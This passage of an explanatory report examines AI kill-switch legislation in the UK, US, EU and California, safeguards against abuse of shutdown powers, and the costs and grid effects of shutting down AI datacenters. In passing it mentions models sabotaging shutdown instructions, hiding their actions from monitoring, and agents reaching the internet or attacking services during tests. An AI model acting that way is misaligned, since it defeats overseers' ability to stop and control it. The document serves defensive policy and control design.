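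Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records the Commons debate on the bill on 16 June 2026. The bill went to the Lords without the clause. There, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar clause, listed in UK Parliament's *Running list of all amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated 14 August. His version covers emergencies caused by any AI system operating from a data centre, so it would apply to internal models. It also puts duties on AI providers, with a maximum prison sentence of two years for breaching them.

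The government rejected the idea on 11 September. "Britain cannot simply turn AI off," a spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), adding that blocking models in the UK wouldn't prevent people elsewhere from developing or misusing them. Hale (2026) takes a headline from the same objection in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The objection is a good argument against relying on a British switch to control AI worldwide, but a weaker one against a power to shut down datacenters in Britain. If a model were attacking hospitals from a datacenter in Kent, shutting down the datacenter would stop it unless it had copies elsewhere.

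Ministers then chose a milder measure. In a statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) promised a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and said the government would consider how the bill could better protect essential services. A week later the government tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring.

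Commentators disagree about how far this amendment goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns of very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require tests. Jack Miller, a businessman whose company monitors its own AI agents, argues in the opinion piece *Cyber security* that the amendment is too weak because it lets the government gather information only after an incident involving a loss of oversight or control. Neither describes a power to order a shutdown. The government still planned to pass the bill on 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

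### The US, the EU and California

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US government a more detailed power than either British clause. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the bill on 23 July. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down a model after certain incidents, including a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct.

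The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell the company to limit access or disable one capability. The company would carry out the order itself, preserve the weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. Officials could then verify this through audits and inspections but wouldn't get direct access to the servers.

The bill covers models that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. It applies only to companies that offer those models to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from them. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would apparently be exempt, as it would under Sobel's clause. The emergency powers also generally exclude behaviour during controlled tests, so the July attack on Hugging Face might not have triggered them. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, which is less than a day's revenue for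 any company that earns over $7.3 billion a year.

Without such a law, officials have used other powers. Qazinform's *U.S. lawmakers propose AI 'kill switch' legislation* mentions temporary government restrictions on the release of Anthropic models because of their cyber capabilities. Lieu said the Commerce Department had relied on export law, which he considered an awkward fit. A specific statute could at least set conditions and provide a right of appeal.

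Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The power covers the EU market rather than the machines that run the model, so a company that complied could still run the same model in Texas for customers elsewhere.

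California came closest to regulating the datacenter itself. Its 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to have a way to shut them down fully, in place before training began. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed to be able to shut down their customers' work as well. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it focused on a model's size rather than how people used the model, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The AI safety law that California passed a year later does not require the ability to shut models down.

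| Measure | Who could order a stop | What it would stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's and Clement-Jones's clauses (UK) | A minister | Datacenters or widely used AI systems | Rejected by the government |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A large developer's model, in stages | Not law |
| AI Act (EU) | European Commission | Supply of a model in the EU | In force |
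| SB 1047 (California) | The bill created no official power to order one | Large models and customers' work on large clusters | Vetoed in 2024 |

An owner in Texas has no general legal duty to install a remote shutdown system. The owner still needs a procedure for government orders, because an official may cite another law, or an impostor may claim to be an official. The owner should settle in advance which office can send an order, how staff will verify it and which lawyer is on call.

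### When the authority is the threat

Governments have often switched off communications for political reasons. In January 2011 Egypt's government ordered internet and phone companies to cut their services during mass protests, and the companies complied. A government that could stop AI services might use the power during an election or to punish a developer whose model produces criticism of it. The British clauses would allow an order when AI "contributed to" a compromise, even through "non-autonomous means". That could cover an attack by a hacker who had asked a chatbot for help, although the minister would still have to believe that the risk was catastrophic.

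A minister could also use the power to order shutdowns to pressure one company for a rival's benefit, without issuing an order. Privately hinting at a shutdown may be enough to win a concession, and leaves no record in any log. The law should therefore require officials to make every demand under this power in writing, and protect staff who report informal threats.

A selective shutdown could be more dangerous than a total one. If a small group could stop every advanced AI system except its own, it would have the only working ones during the crisis it had created. To prevent this, no single office should hold enough keys to shut down several sites, and the government's own systems should come under the same rules. Foreign suppliers could also cut off access. In *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, Kelly (2026) reports calls for British firms to depend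 less on foreign technology, since a British switch would not prevent this.

### Warrants, time limits, logs, appeals and compensation

Requiring a judge's warrant before every shutdown would be too slow, given that OpenAI's agents were on the internet a day after their tests resumed. British surveillance law offers a workable model. A judge normally has to approve a minister's interception warrant before it takes effect, but in urgent cases the judge can review it up to three working days later. A shutdown law could let officials order a short shutdown on their own and require a judge's approval to extend it.

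Neither British clause sets a time limit. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate, but the shutdown wouldn't depend on a vote. Under the UK's general emergency law, emergency regulations last at most 30 days, and they lapse sooner unless Parliament approves them within seven days of receiving them. A shutdown order should expire in a similar way. When it does, the owner should be allowed to restart the machines, but they shouldn't restart automatically.

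Public logs deter abuse if officials can't rewrite them. Some reasons for an order have to stay secret for a while, for instance because they describe a weakness that others could exploit. The authority can still publish the time and target of the order at once, with a cryptographic hash of the written reasons. When it releases the reasons later, anyone can compute their hash and compare it with the published one to confirm that nobody has changed them.

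A right of appeal is useful only if someone independent hears the case quickly. Under the US bill, a company could ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider within 48 hours, and could later go to a federal appeals court. The restrictions would stay in force in the meantime. That is reasonable for a few days, but a company could lose its customers while waiting for a court, so the law should set a deadline for the ruling.

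Sobel's clause provides for written notice and a High Court application only when officials use a separate enforcement power, which lets them close premises or turn off systems themselves if they suspect that an operator is breaking the regulations. Even then, the operator is promised notice only after officials have acted. An operator that received an ordinary shutdown order would have to rely on judicial review, the general procedure for challenging government decisions. Computer Weekly overstates these protections when it reports that operators would get as much notice as possible and could challenge a shutdown in the High Court. In Clement-Jones's version, the notice rule also mistakenly refers to the subsection on prison terms instead of the one on enforcement.

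Compensation makes officials consider the losses a mistaken order would cause other people. The British clauses would let the High Court award it, but again only for the enforcement power. A regulator that had to pay from its budget might hesitate in a real emergency, so a central government fund would be better. The fund should pay nothing to a company whose negligence caused the emergency, or companies would have less reason to prevent one.

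## What a shutdown costs in lost service, restart time and grid stability

Compensating an owner for a shutdown, or deciding whether an alarm justifies one, requires an estimate of its cost. The lost computing time is easy to price. The other costs depend on who was using the site, how well it restarts and how the sudden loss of a very large customer affects the electricity grid.

### From the last checkpoint to the first repair

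For a site with 100,000 accelerators, we can plausibly assume that each costs its owner $2 an hour. Abilene's estimated cost of $31.2 billion, spread over 400,000 GPUs and five years, comes to $1.78 per GPU-hour before electricity.

An abrupt shutdown destroys the work done since the last checkpoint, which costs $100,000 on average if the site saves one every hour. Giving the jobs two minutes to save before the shutdown avoids nearly all of this loss. If the site is down for 12 hours, the idle hardware costs another $2.4 million, because the chips lose value whether or not they are running.

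For a training site, that is most of the cost, though the model also arrives half a day late. Shutting down a site that serves users also interrupts their service. A service that earns $10 billion a year takes in about $14 million in 12 hours, though it wouldn't lose all of that, since subscribers have already paid and some users come back later. The company can normally move users to another site, but if the model itself is the danger, staff have to disable that failover, which makes the shutdowns that matter most for safety the most expensive.

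Outages at ordinary datacenters have disrupted hospitals and emergency services. During the July 2022 heatwave, cooling failed at both datacenters of Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust. Staff went back to paper records, postponed some appointments and operations, and took weeks to restore every system. After the battery fire in Daejeon, South Koreans could still phone the emergency number 119 but for a time couldn't send it texts or video. A-Team Insight warns of similar harm in finance, where trading, settlement and risk systems may depend on the building that houses the target of a shutdown order.

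A site with one AI developer as its tenant has fewer unrelated customers, but the developer may not know that a hospital uses software built on its model. The developer's contracts should therefore require customers to declare any use that affects people's safety and to keep a fallback that works without the model.

Restarting servers after a power loss can cause further faults. In January 2016 a brief power disruption restarted about a quarter of the servers at GitHub, which hosts software code. Some then failed to recognise their own drives, and the service was down for about two hours. British Airways had a more serious failure in May 2017, when a contractor cut the power at a datacenter near Heathrow and an uncontrolled reconnection damaged equipment. It disrupted about 75,000 passengers' journeys and cost the airline tens of millions of pounds.

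If 0.5% of the 25,000 servers at our example site failed to restart, staff would have 125 to repair. At 14 repairs a day, the rate used earlier, this would take about nine days. They would still have to follow the repair procedure described earlier, even though everyone would be in a hurry.

Even an orderly shutdown can damage hardware if the cooling pumps stop before the chips do. If a 120-kilowatt rack and its pipes hold 100 litres of water, the water warms by about 17°C a minute once it stops circulating. Accelerators normally slow down and then switch themselves off when they overheat, but other equipment in the room may not. In August 2023, a voltage dip on the grid tripped chillers at a Microsoft site near Sydney. The night team of three couldn't restart them quickly enough, so heat damaged some storage hardware and staff had to power down servers. Microsoft then increased the team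 to seven.

### The price of a false alarm

Suppose an automatic trigger has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each day, independently of other days. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. With ten such triggers, it would be about 97%.

One trigger produces an average of 0.365 false alarms a year. If each stops the whole site for 12 hours, the idle hardware costs about $876,000 a year. The table compares this with the cost if a person checks the alarms or if only part of the site stops. It assumes that the person rejects nine out of ten false alarms, and that a partial stop pauses one hall of 12,500 accelerators for an hour.

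| Response to an alarm | Idle cost of one false stop | Average idle cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole site automatically | $2.4 million | $876,000 |
| Stop the whole site if a person confirms | $2.4 million | $88,000 |
| Pause one hall automatically | $25,000 | $9,000 |
| Pause one hall, then stop the site if a person confirms | $25,000, or $2.4 million if wrongly confirmed | $97,000 |

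But the person may also reject a real alarm. Suppose that happens one time in ten, and that a real emergency occurs once a century on average. Human confirmation then saves about $790,000 a year but adds a 0.1% yearly chance of missing an emergency, so it is worthwhile only if a missed emergency would cost less than about $790 million. Most hardware faults would cost less than that, but the theft of a frontier model might not. Including customers' losses from false shutdowns would raise this threshold, and including the harm done while someone checks the alarm would lower it.

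Pausing one hall while the alarm is being confirmed costs only $9,000 a year more than confirmation alone, and it stops the suspicious jobs in the meantime. This works only if the alarm identifies the right hall. If nobody answers within the hour, the pause should automatically extend to more halls, because an attacker may have prevented the people on duty from responding.

### Accidental shutdowns

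In January 2005 a customer at a Seattle datacenter pressed the emergency power-off button and took down LiveJournal, a blogging service hosted there. LiveJournal took about a day to recover, largely because staff had to check and repair its databases. Datacenters commonly protect such buttons with a hinged cover and an alarm that sounds when someone lifts the cover.

A cover over an emergency button prevents accidental presses, but it won't stop an insider who wants to cause a shutdown. In April 2007, a contractor at California's grid operator broke the glass over an emergency button and pressed it, which cut the operator off from the electricity market for about two hours. His computer access had ended after a dispute, but his door card still worked.

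A mistyped command can do as much damage as pressing a button. In May 2014 an administrator at the cloud company Joyent meant to restart a few servers but restarted every server in a datacenter. Customers' machines were down for 20 minutes to two and a half hours. Joyent reported that it then changed its tool so that one command could no longer restart them all.

Amazon had a similar accident in February 2017, when an engineer removed too many servers from its S3 storage service. The outage lasted about four hours, partly because Amazon hadn't fully restarted the affected systems in its larger regions for years. Amazon's tool now removes servers more slowly and keeps a minimum number running. A security shutdown must be able to stop everything, which these limits would prevent, so it should have its own command and keys rather than be an option in a maintenance tool.

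### What happens on the grid

A power grid has to match generation to demand from second to second. When a large load suddenly disconnects, the turbines receive the same steam or gas but meet less resistance, so they speed up and the frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (Hz). Voltage rises too, because less power flows through the lines.

This happened in Virginia on 10 July 2024. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the grid, and its *Incident Review* traces the event to a failed surge protector on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

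Datacenters in the area switched to backup supplies, as designed. Some had controls that count voltage dips. These controls typically switch a datacenter to backup after three dips within a minute and keep it there until someone switches it back by hand. At the third dip, the grid lost about 1,260 megawatts (MW) of load, which didn't return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from datacenters, and no utility equipment had disconnected any of them.

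Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and settled in about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above nominal, and operators switched off equipment that was supporting it. NERC didn't consider either rise dangerous, but warned that larger losses could be.

A larger loss of datacenter load occurred on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, a line failure led datacenters to drop 2,970 MW. The resulting high voltage then caused a second group to drop 1,099 MW. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, and operators took nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within limits. The second drop is relevant to shutdown design because it shows that one group of sites leaving the grid can cause others to disconnect.

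Shutting down all 1,200 MW at Abilene would remove less load than either event. But Texas has its own grid, much smaller than the eastern one, so each lost megawatt moves the frequency further. In 2025 its operator, ERCOT, estimated that the grid could safely absorb a sudden loss of about 2,600 MW of load. Abilene could account for almost half of that, depending on how much of its power comes from its own turbines.

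### New rules for large loads

In May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), asks grid companies to take seven actions, including finding out how fast each datacenter's demand can rise or fall, in megawatts per minute, and setting up a way to send the datacenter instructions. The companies had to reply to the alert but face no penalty for ignoring its advice. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the urgency to changes in demand that happen within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to react.

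In July the federal energy regulator, FERC (2026), ordered NERC to write binding rules, with the first set due by the end of December. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarises the August drafts, which cover sites of 50 MW or more on high-voltage connections. Site operators would have to follow the grid operator's instructions, keep a line open for person-to-person calls and detect when that line fails. Owners would have to record when their circuit breakers operate. Those records could help prove that a shutdown happened, since they don't come from the servers.

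In mid-October, the rules still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

PJM (2026) would require large sites to stay connected through specified voltage and frequency disturbances from 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have a year to comply. PJM plans to develop limits later on how fast a site's demand may change. California's grid operator, CAISO, has already proposed such limits in its *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026).

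### Taking a gigawatt off the grid

These rules are mainly a response to disconnections that surprised grid operators. An owner planning a shutdown can disturb the grid much less by switching off one building at a time. Abilene's eight buildings will each draw about 150 MW, a tenth of the load lost in July 2024. At one building a minute, the last goes off seven minutes after the first, within the ten-minute limit suggested earlier for drills.

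As soon as the keyholders approve the order, the site should notify the grid operator, without asking for permission. It should say how many megawatts of load it will drop and how quickly, so that the operator can turn down generators. It can explain the reason later, because an insider in the operator's control room could leak it.

Some emergencies can't wait seven minutes. The site can take the usual first step, cutting the external network, immediately because it hardly changes power demand. If servers in one building are ignoring stop commands, the owner can cut power to that building at once and reduce the others in stages. The owner should still be able to cut power to the whole campus at once if nobody knows which building is affected or if lives are at risk. The grid has to be able to survive this anyway, since a fault could disconnect the campus without warning. Before the site opens,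 the owner should agree this exception in writing with the grid operator and tell it the worst-case drop in demand.

Reconnecting to the grid needs as much care as disconnecting. NERC considers how fast large loads reconnect just as important as how fast generators change their output. A site that can shut down in seven minutes may need hours to come back, and the owner should include those hours when estimating the length of the outage.

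### Cheaper responses and what they leave running

Switching off the power is the most expensive response and often a poor first choice. The costs in the table are for the same 100,000 accelerators.

| Response | What it costs | What danger remains |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the site from outside networks | Users lose the service, but training can continue | The model can still damage systems inside the site, and an insider can still carry data out |
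| Throttle computing to half speed | $100,000 an hour in lost computing | Everything continues, and a small dangerous job may hardly slow down |
| Pause all jobs | $200,000 an hour, with a quick restart | Someone who controls the scheduler can resume them, and altered firmware still runs |
| Power off | $200,000 an hour, plus restart faults and the effect on the grid | Copies at other sites and stolen checkpoints |

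Throttling is probably the weakest choice in a security emergency. It suits a cooling fault or an electricity shortage, where using less power solves the problem. Pausing preserves the contents of memory, which investigators may need and which powering off would erase. Pausing first therefore makes sense if the site is already isolated and staff trust the scheduler.

Steps narrower than a full shutdown can keep service running for most customers. A-Team Insight recommends that companies be able to revoke an AI system's credentials, block its tools, freeze its task queue and lock the data it uses. These steps leave almost no hardware idle, but staff can take them only if they already know which accounts, tools and data each system uses. Otherwise, A-Team Insight warns, they may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and shutting down unrelated services.

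### Whether anyone would use an expensive switch

Operators may not use a shutdown switch when it is needed if using it costs millions of dollars. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in July 1988, two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the pipeline they shared with it, which fed the fire. Stopping production was expensive, and their managers hesitated. The disaster killed 167 people. Operators can fail to use even a far cheaper stop, as when OpenAI let its test continue after the alert of 27 June 2026.

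The best response is to make the first step familiar and limit the disruption it causes. Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord when they see a problem. The first pull calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the leader can't solve the problem before the car reaches a set point. Workers pull the cord routinely because doing so rarely causes much disruption. A datacenter's equivalent is the duty officer's one-hour pause, provided that the officer doesn't have to justify the lost revenue afterwards.

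Rehearsal also makes larger stops cheaper. Pausing a hall for two hours every quarter costs $200,000 a year in idle hardware. If the practice cuts a full outage from 12 hours to 4, it saves $1.6 million each time the whole site has to stop. Rehearsals would then break even with one full stop every eight years and save money if stops were more frequent, even before counting the effect on customers.

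Even with practice, the hardest decision will be whether to stop a popular service for days on uncertain evidence. The owner can make a full stop more likely by setting the conditions for it in advance.

A datacenter that regularly practises switching off a hall might also get a grid connection sooner or on better terms. In June 2026 FERC asked six regional grid operators to consider flexible service for customers that can reduce their demand on request, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The orders don't cover ERCOT's grid in Texas, so an owner at Abilene would have to negotiate separately.
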